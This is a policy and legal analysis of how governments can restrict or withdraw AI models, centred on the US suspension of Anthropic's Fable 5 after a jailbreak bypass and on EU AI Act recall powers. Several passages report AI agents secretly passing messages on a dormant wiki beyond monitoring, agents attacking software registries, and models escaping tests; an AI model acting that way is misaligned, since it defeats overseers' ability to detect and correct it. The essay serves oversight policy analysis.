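CNAS gives some reasons to take the government's worry seriously. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, because a method can work throughout a long task and still work for only a few kinds of attack. But an official who had read the documentation could reasonably doubt that Amazon's bypass would be the last or the worst. Newer methods of attack had also made jailbreaks easier to find. In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

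That last example also counts against the order. GPT-5.5 had the more serious kind of weakness, but according to CNAS, the directive against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The government may have thought Fable was more dangerous because the model behind its safeguards was more capable, but it didn't say so.

Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. None of this shows that the security concern was a pretext. But without a published finding, outsiders had to decide whether to believe the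 government, which had a grievance against Anthropic, or Anthropic, which had a product to sell.

### What the later tests found

Anthropic spent the suspension reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. On these results, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that was unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so others can repeat them.

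One part of Anthropic's account is less convincing. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, and its 30 June account added the exploit code. The company then described everything the bypass had unlocked as routine defensive work, which the classifiers block only out of caution. But a few days later it published a fuller list of what the classifiers are for, which included exploit development among the high-risk activities they are meant to block. So the safeguard probably did fail to block something Anthropic wanted blocked, even if anyone could have got the same code from another model. There is no evidence that this caused harm.

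Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testers, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view fairly, the department's technical staff thought well even of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension. But Anthropic benefits from that assessment and is the public's only source for it.

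Later independent evidence also favours Anthropic. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI published this on 29 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result cannot show how strong Fable 5's safeguards were on 12 June. It does suggest that the government had not singled out the developer with the weakest safeguards, though a weak safeguard matters less on a less capable model.

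The government lifted the controls after a repair and promises from Anthropic to give it earlier access to the company's most capable models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Perez approves of the way the government restored access in stages as evidence came in, which existing rules on stopping AI systems rarely provide for. But nobody published the test Anthropic had to pass before access was restored.

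### Why the government used export controls

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. They can also apply inside the United States, because giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology may count as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the directive the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

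The Commerce Department probably used these powers because it already had them. Perez notes that Congress has enacted no general federal power to stop an AI system, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July. The EU, by contrast, has written recall powers into its legislation.

Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. The concern was what Fable might do for anyone who got past its safeguards, but the directive restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian hospital lost a tool for defending its network. The directive led to a general withdrawal only because Anthropic could not separate its users this way, so the government never had to justify one.

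President Trump had signed a related order, Executive Order 14,409, on 2 June, ten days before the directive. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

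Section 3(c) of the executive order rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order does not forbid all intervention, because section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The directive against Anthropic therefore did not contradict the order, but, as Perez observes, the order gave it no legal basis either. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, so there was no agreed process to follow in June.

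The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out. It suggests that Congress might look at how the suspension affects companies' compliance. Some developers may cooperate to avoid a sudden order, while others may hold back for fear that early access would give officials the evidence for one.

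### How OpenAI's model was delayed by request

A request citing cybersecurity concerns was enough for the government to hold back GPT-5.6 without export controls. By 26 June OpenAI was staggering the release, and by 9 July the model was out, according to the Guardian reports that Perez cites. The request was based on voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar arrangements by May 2026.

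A request can be quick and limited, but officials need no particular amount of evidence to make one, and a company that agrees has no order to challenge. Calling a request voluntary was also questionable at the time. If Politico's report is right, Anthropic had refused one shortly before it received an order, and OpenAI would have known what had happened to Anthropic.

### The rule behind the dispute

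A simple rule for deciding when to stop a system is to compare the expected harm with the cost of stopping:

**Stop if p × H > C**

Here p is the probability of a harm that stopping would prevent, H is the size of that harm, and C is the damage done by stopping, including lost revenue and disruption to users. American lawyers may recognise the idea from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test for negligence, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss. Rearranged, the rule is to stop if p is greater than C/H, so a decision-maker needs less evidence when the possible harm is worse.

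Neither side put its case this way in June, but the rule helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that a serious cyberattack would cost $20 billion and that suspending the model until someone repairs the safeguard would cost $50 million. The trigger is then 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Suppose also that everyone accepts a 1% chance that an attacker will use the bypass in such an attack before the repair. (All these figures are invented.)

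| What the decision-maker counts | p | p × H | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack that uses the bypass | 1% | $200 million | $50 million | Stop |
| Only attacks that other models could not have supported | 0.05% | $10 million | $50 million | Continue |
| Those attacks, plus the chance that a worse bypass follows | 0.55% | $110 million | $50 million | Stop |
| The same attacks, with the cost of delays to other developers' models | 0.55% | $110 million | $500 million | Continue |

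The result changes three times, though nobody disputes that the bypass works or what it revealed. In the second row, the decision-maker assumes that 19 in 20 attackers would have succeeded with another model anyway, so stopping this model prevents only a twentieth of the harm. This was the core of Anthropic's argument, and it is the right way to count the harm prevented if the weaker models are adequate substitutes.

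The government's best reply is in the third row of the table. A small bypass found within days of release may be a sign of larger ones, which could expose abilities that only this model has. The table puts the chance of an attack by that route at 0.5%, which is enough to reverse the result. Anthropic would reply that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so finding one is little evidence that a universal one is close. The evidence on this technical question was mixed. Thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but the AI Security Institute had made quick progress.

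The last row depends on whose losses count. Anthropic lost the revenue, its customers lost the service, and the government bore little of either loss directly. Greenberg Traurig's advice indicates how far the disruption spread. Customers had to look for Fable or Mythos inside their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, and to check which foreign employees could reach them. Anthropic's warning that the same standard would halt all new releases is also a claim about C. That claim is fair if the government would apply the standard to everyone, which it had not done.

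New evidence can also make a justified stop unjustified. If two weeks of testing cut the chance of an attack through a worse bypass from 0.5% to 0.05%, the expected harm in the third row falls to $20 million, and a further suspension at the same cost would fail the test. Thin evidence is therefore more acceptable for a short emergency stop than for an open-ended one, provided somebody uses the time to collect better evidence. The directive led to that kind of work, but Anthropic's announcement mentioned no date by which the government had to justify the controls again.

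The rule is much less useful when H is enormous. If the possible loss is $2 trillion, a probability of 1 in 40,000 justifies the same $50 million stop, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new model that precisely. The answer then depends mostly on who has to prove their case. In June, Anthropic in practice had to satisfy the government before its models could return. Under the process Anthropic wanted, officials would have had to produce technical evidence first.

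### Four criteria for the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" covers anything from a trivial lapse to a complete collapse of a model's safeguards. In its announcement of Fable's return, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
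- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July that Anthropic had published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. An assessor adds up four scores to assign the jailbreak one of five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. The assessor may raise the final level, for example if a repair is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

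If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak goes to the bottom level. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner can already detect it.

On Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's bypass would presumably also rate zero. It is sensible to count only the harm a stop could prevent, but when many developers' models improve together, each developer can say that a jailbreak of its model adds little to what attackers can get from the others, even though attackers gain a great deal from all of them combined. A developer with poor safeguards could even lower the severity rating of jailbreaks of its competitors' models by making dangerous help widely available.

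The criteria also cover only part of the decision rule. Capability gain and breadth mostly concern the size of the harm, and the other two criteria mostly concern its probability, but none measures what would be lost by stopping. The scale can therefore help a company decide which jailbreak to repair first, but not when to withdraw a model. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw a model at any severity level.

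CNAS had suggested similar criteria four days before Anthropic's announcement: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could use it. The larger difference is that CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the assessment. They would reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. The response could be a repair, identity checks on users or, at most, cutting off public access.

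### Whether developers should write their own test

The proposal has since moved to an industry body. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, had proposed a rating system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the test for judging a developer's safeguards has so far come from developers.

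It makes sense for AI companies to write the first draft of the criteria. They see more jailbreaks than anyone else and know which ones are hard to repair. Software companies already rate security flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal on that scale. Published criteria also restrain the companies that write them a little, since anyone can point out when a company has ignored them.

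Anthropic still has a plain conflict of interest. It had just spent two weeks arguing that weaker models could do what Fable had done, and it then proposed a scale under which the assessment ends if that argument is true. The argument may well be right. But whoever applies the scale must choose which models to compare, how hard to try with each, and what counts as "widely available", and those choices can decide the score. It is therefore more important for the scorer to be independent than for the writer of the criteria to be.

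Outsiders gained some ability to check after the suspension, when Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers. The programme pays nothing and does not cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

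Microsoft is one of the companies drafting the criteria, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should set standards for safety and robustness, building on the industry's methods while keeping authority over the requirements. It also argues that the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before release. If there had been an agreed severity scale on 12 June, the Commerce Department could have stated how severe it thought the bypass was without revealing how it worked, and CAISI could have checked that rating against other models during the suspension.

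## Regulators that can order a model restricted or withdrawn

The US government had to use an export law to restrict Fable 5, but the EU has a law about AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its general-purpose models, require it to reduce risks and fine it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In an extreme case, the Commission can order a model withdrawn from the European market. By early December, it had sent many questions but announced no orders.

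### From a first report to a recall

A case can start with a report from the developer. The AI Act says that some general-purpose models, broadly the most capable, carry "systemic risk". Under Article 55, their developers must tell the AI Office about any serious incident without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

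A warning can also come from the scientific panel, up to 60 independent experts whom the Commission appoints for two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may begin work on a "qualified alert" whenever they like, but the panel can issue one only if a majority of all its members agrees. If they need a developer's documents, the member leading the work must get the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse to request them. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they receive no pay for working on alerts they start themselves.

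The majority rule protects developers from a single alarmed expert, but it also slows the panel's urgent warnings. The panel also has to get confidential evidence from the office it is supposed to alert.

After that, the Commission makes every decision that binds the developer.

| Step | Who decides | What the developer may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer | It describes the incident and its planned remedies |
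| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Nothing at this stage |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission | Documents and explanations |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission, which may appoint outside experts | Objections to an expert's independence |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | Commitments that might make the order unnecessary |
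| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | Written observations, with at least 21 days to prepare them |

When the Commission requests information, it must give the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and by when, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows lawyers to reply for a developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

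The European Commission can evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether its developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It allows evaluators access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, and lets them see whatever the developer's employees can see. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR had no comparable access or powers at OpenAI.

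Under the same rules, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer during at least the previous twelve months. METR's recent agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore count against it. That would be awkward, since few other groups have investigated incidents of this kind.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Article 93 lets the AI Office act after finding either a breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk. The Office can require the developer to meet its obligations or reduce the risk and, in the most extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring anything, it may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments that the Commission can make legally binding. This gives a developer a good reason to propose its own fix early, and a case could end in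 a negotiated promise, much as the dispute over Fable 5 did.

The Commission can move faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. It may then keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before opening formal proceedings, on a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act (one that looks sound before the developer has fully answered it). This standard of evidence is fairly low, but an official who thought a model was dangerous and could not name a duty the developer had neglected would still have to take the slower route. In practice, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is so broad that a lawyer could probably find a breach in most frightening cases.

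The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the main rules, refusing access or defying an order. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and, on request, the documents they mention. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file without redactions.

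Those protections apply to fines. For other orders, Article 94 of the Act applies the EU's general rules on product safety. The authority must state its grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, but it may skip that second step if the matter is too urgent. Anthropic complained in June that the American directive gave no details of the security concern. In Europe, the company would have been entitled to know the grounds, though perhaps not to any more warning.

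### What the Commission has done since August

Before it had these powers, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. In May it had an offer of access to a new OpenAI model but was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos, IAPP reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may not be why ENISA gained access to Mythos, because Anthropic had already offered it.

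The AI Office is also small for the job. It has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stein and colleagues had suggested hundreds for a large jurisdiction.

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in the last week of August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Cornelißen relays a report that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems, were in close contact with the office,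 so they may not have received a formal request at that stage.

The first serious incident report of the new period concerned OpenAI's agents. Outside researchers found that the agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in a way nobody intended. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the law requires reporting without undue delay, the incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before they spoke publicly.

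The Next Web points out that this case fits the reporting rules badly. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. The duties in Article 55 also begin only when a developer places a model on the market, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether that was true of the model behind these agents. More basically, a developer cannot report what it has not noticed, and none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents on the wiki.

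When a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On the same day, researchers published details of another attack by OpenAI agents, in May, on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. Regnier was only describing the law, and no order followed.

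dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had formally demanded information from both companies. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns whether developers can still detect new incidents.

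Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to follow these requests with the full range of powers, up to removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check for itself what developers claim about computing power and test results. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission answered that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

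### Whether the AI Act covers a test that escapes

The legal dispute is whether the AI Act, which exempts research activities, applies to these incidents, since both companies' models broke out during tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that legal experts doubted in October whether the Act covers such a failure. OpenAI has another argument, because it says that a model it never released had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

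Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover unreleased models despite the exemption. The question will come up again because developers increasingly use such models to help build their successors. If the exemption covered all of that work, the EU's regulator would have no authority over a model while only its developer can see what it does.

The Commission may be able to avoid the question in OpenAI's case. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by 9 July, four days before the attack ended. If the company sold that model in the EU, it had to give the Commission an assessment of the model's risks, and the model's conduct in the test was surely relevant to that assessment. Timing is still a difficulty, because the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 but the Commission's power to impose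 fines began only after the attack.

The Commission had no obvious emergency to stop, which helps explain why it could spend four months on questions when the American directive came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The US government thought that anyone might misuse a model then on sale. By the time the Commission had its powers, the attack on Hugging Face was over and OpenAI had disclosed it. The delay would be harder to defend if the replies showed that the same weaknesses remain.

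### When a lawful system is still dangerous

National authorities, not the Commission, supervise most high-risk systems, such as the hospital's triage model. They have three main powers, and which one applies depends on what is wrong.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires the national authority to make a company correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the Act within at most fifteen working days. If the company does not comply, the authority must restrict or remove the system itself. If the Commission finds the national measure justified, every other EU country must also act against the system.

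Under Article 83, an authority can eventually restrict or recall a system solely because it lacks technical documentation or the CE mark, the label used to declare that a product complies with EU rules.

Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Suppose the authority finds the triage model's tests, records and instructions in order, but also finds that the model misjudges seriously ill patients when nurses type short notes. The authority must then require the developer to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. This might mean changing the model, adding a warning to the instructions or requiring a nurse to check every non-urgent ranking.

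The developer cannot defend itself by proving that it followed the rules. It has to dispute the danger, perhaps by showing that nurses working without the model miss just as many patients, or propose a milder remedy. Legislators cannot foresee every way a system may hurt people, and without Article 82 developers could use any gap in the rules as a defence. A company might still reasonably complain that it can no longer know in advance what the law demands.

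The finding has less effect in other countries than one under Article 79. Perez observes that the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified and may propose others, and that the rest of the EU has no automatic duty to follow. The same model could therefore keep ranking patients in another member state.

None of these articles lets an official switch a system off. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a "stop button" or something similar, but it is for the people overseeing the system at the hospital, and no public authority may use it. An authority has to order a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system's use, and rely on the company to carry it out. Perez calls the two levels poorly integrated. A more immediate limitation is that authorities will have little to measure compliance against until December 2027 or later. Articles 82 and 83 have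 applied since August, but most of the duties on high-risk systems do not begin until then.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Perez found only a few other countries whose AI laws let officials order a halt. The laws differ mainly in what has to happen before officials can give that order.

| Law | Trigger | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown |
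| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force January 2026) | An investigation finds that a company broke its safety duties | The science minister can order it to end or correct the breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force March 2026) | A serious incident | Agencies can require suspension, recall or reassessment |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | Regulators can suspend the service |
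| China, rules on human-like AI (in force July 2026) | The provider refuses to make corrections | Regulators can order the service to stop |

Korea's older law comes closest to an emergency power to shut a system down. Officials can demand a shutdown without proving a violation, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law only lets the minister recommend that companies build in a way to shut down, so an agency might demand a shutdown that the company cannot perform. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no office responsible for using it, would work in an emergency. The newer act requires companies to monitor and respond to accidents but gives no one a further power to stop a running system.

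Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of these. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, officials may request a suspension if they determine that a system poses a risk of serious harm, even if it has not yet caused any.

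The Chinese rules mostly concern the content a service generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. The 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate people are somewhat broader, since a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. This duty to keep records is surprisingly rare, and it is sensible because a hasty shutdown can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

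Whether a regulator could act in the German wiki case depends on what triggers its powers. Korea's emergency power would not apply, because eighteen thousand messages on an abandoned website put nobody's life in imminent danger. China's content rules would be relevant only if the messages themselves were unlawful. Vietnam's authorities might be able to act if they counted the episode as a serious incident. Yet when agents exchange messages for two months where their developer isn't looking, that is good evidence of an oversight failure, perhaps better evidence than many events that cause visible harm.

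### Reports without a power to act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents. These can include a model deceiving its developer, so a company may have to report a failure that has hurt nobody. SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to make most reports, but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The current version of the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

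A developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty, but Perez finds that neither law authorizes anyone to interrupt the model during or after the incident. If California's Office of Emergency Services learned that a widely used model had been deceiving its developer, it would have no power under SB 53 to order a suspension.

The history of SB 53 offers a likely explanation. A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which passed a year later, has the word "transparency" in its title and mainly requires developers to publish and report. The RAISE Act's current text uses the same wording as SB 53 for incidents involving deception.

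There is also a reasonable argument for having separate offices receive reports and issue orders, since a developer may write more frankly to an office that cannot shut down its product. The argument would be stronger if reporting were voluntary, as it is in some schemes for pilots and doctors. Here the law penalizes developers for failing to report, and a developer with something serious to hide has reason to fear publicity and lawsuits whatever the office's powers. In the EU, incident reports go to the same office that can demand documents and pursue a recall. This may make developers more guarded, but it lets the office act on a worrying report.

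California does require a fast halt in one much less dangerous situation. Under its AI Transparency Act, if a business alters an AI system it has licensed so that the system can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the business must stop using the system, though everyone else can continue using it. Twelve states have passed laws requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation.

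A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to cut off access to a model or shut it down. The bill had not become law when Perez completed his survey in October.

### Seven rules out of forty

That survey covers forty instruments, including laws, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Perez looked for legally binding provisions that let officials stop an AI system, oblige a company to stop it, or require a built-in means of stopping it. Seven instruments contain such a provision: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, and the two Korean, two Chinese and one Vietnamese laws described above. The other thirty-three either do not mention stopping a system or mention it without legal force.

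The proportion slightly understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which closely resemble one another, and twelve are not national or regional rules. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen contain a binding requirement. The survey shows a larger gap in what those requirements cover. Only the EU, Vietnam and the older Korean law provide a way to stop a system in operation, and in the EU the hospital or other deployer controls that stop. The other laws suspend a service or withdraw a licence. Only Article 93 of the AI Act applies to the underlying general-purpose model.

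Several of the rules also let the company decide whether it must stop. The EU's Code asks developers to withdraw a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. The Chinese duty to limit a chatbot begins when the provider discovers a major security threat, and a provider may be slow to discover one if limiting the chatbot would be expensive. Developers' own frameworks also leave the decision to the developer, and they impose no fine for a wrong judgment. A law that requires a company to stop can have little effect if only the company may decide that the condition for stopping has been met.

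Perez left out laws that govern older activities that now use AI, such as driving. This is reasonable in a survey of AI law, but those laws give officials some of their most practical powers over AI.

### Permits and bans

A driverless car needs permission to use public roads, and the authority that grants it can also restrict or withdraw it. Texas law, for example, requires the state's motor vehicle department to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition.

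California used this kind of control on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

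California could withdraw Waymo's permission to drive on one kind of road without proving that the whole system was dangerous. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still be unfit for a road where it ignores a police roadblock. Waymo says that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but even if that is right, it does not address the state's concern.

General-purpose models are harder to divide up this way, though a regulator could try to restrict autonomous agents, for example, but not ordinary chat. The bigger difference is that officials in the EU or the United States who want a general-purpose model withdrawn must build a case against it, usually with evidence that the developer holds, because the developer needs no licence to release it. Waymo, by contrast, needs the state's consent to return to the freeway. China is closer to a permit system, because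 many public AI services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

Other governments wait until the harm is plain. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people had used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The images were public, so officials could tell that the safeguards had failed without testing the model or seeing the company's records. The blocks only partly protected people in the two countries, because users elsewhere could still make images of them. This method also depends on people being able to see the harm, so no government could have used it against the agents on the German wiki during the two months before researchers found them.

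## Watchdog complaints, attorneys general and courts

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which had been in force for less than six weeks. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks under the act, and the group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

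### Two columns of a table

The dispute is about one entry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A table there lists dangerous abilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. For a model at the "High" level in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use within OpenAI, and sets no other condition for this requirement.

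OpenAI does include a condition in the risk column. It warns that a model able to get past the company's technical restraints could undermine control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but applied the long-range autonomy condition to the safeguards as well, and it believed the model lacked that autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous and would clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

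The Midas Project probably has the better argument about the wording. The table makes autonomy a condition of the risk that calls for protection against misalignment, but it leaves that condition out of the safeguards column. A second table already covers long-range autonomy and requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the safeguards are presumably meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the relevant risk depends on autonomy.

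The facts are also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. An outside security lab found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, which supports OpenAI. But government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its own results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

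OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first approach to both capabilities, the safeguards would probably have been required on either reading. It conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for the report.

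### Who interprets a rule that the developer wrote

While the framework was voluntary, OpenAI could decide such questions itself. Now that compliance is a legal duty, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains, a court has the final say on what the framework means, but only if someone entitled to sue brings a case. Until then, OpenAI's interpretation prevails in practice.

A judge would have to decide how much weight to give OpenAI's account of what it meant. In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A safety framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because OpenAI could have written a clearer rule, and it clarified this one only when it needed the exception.

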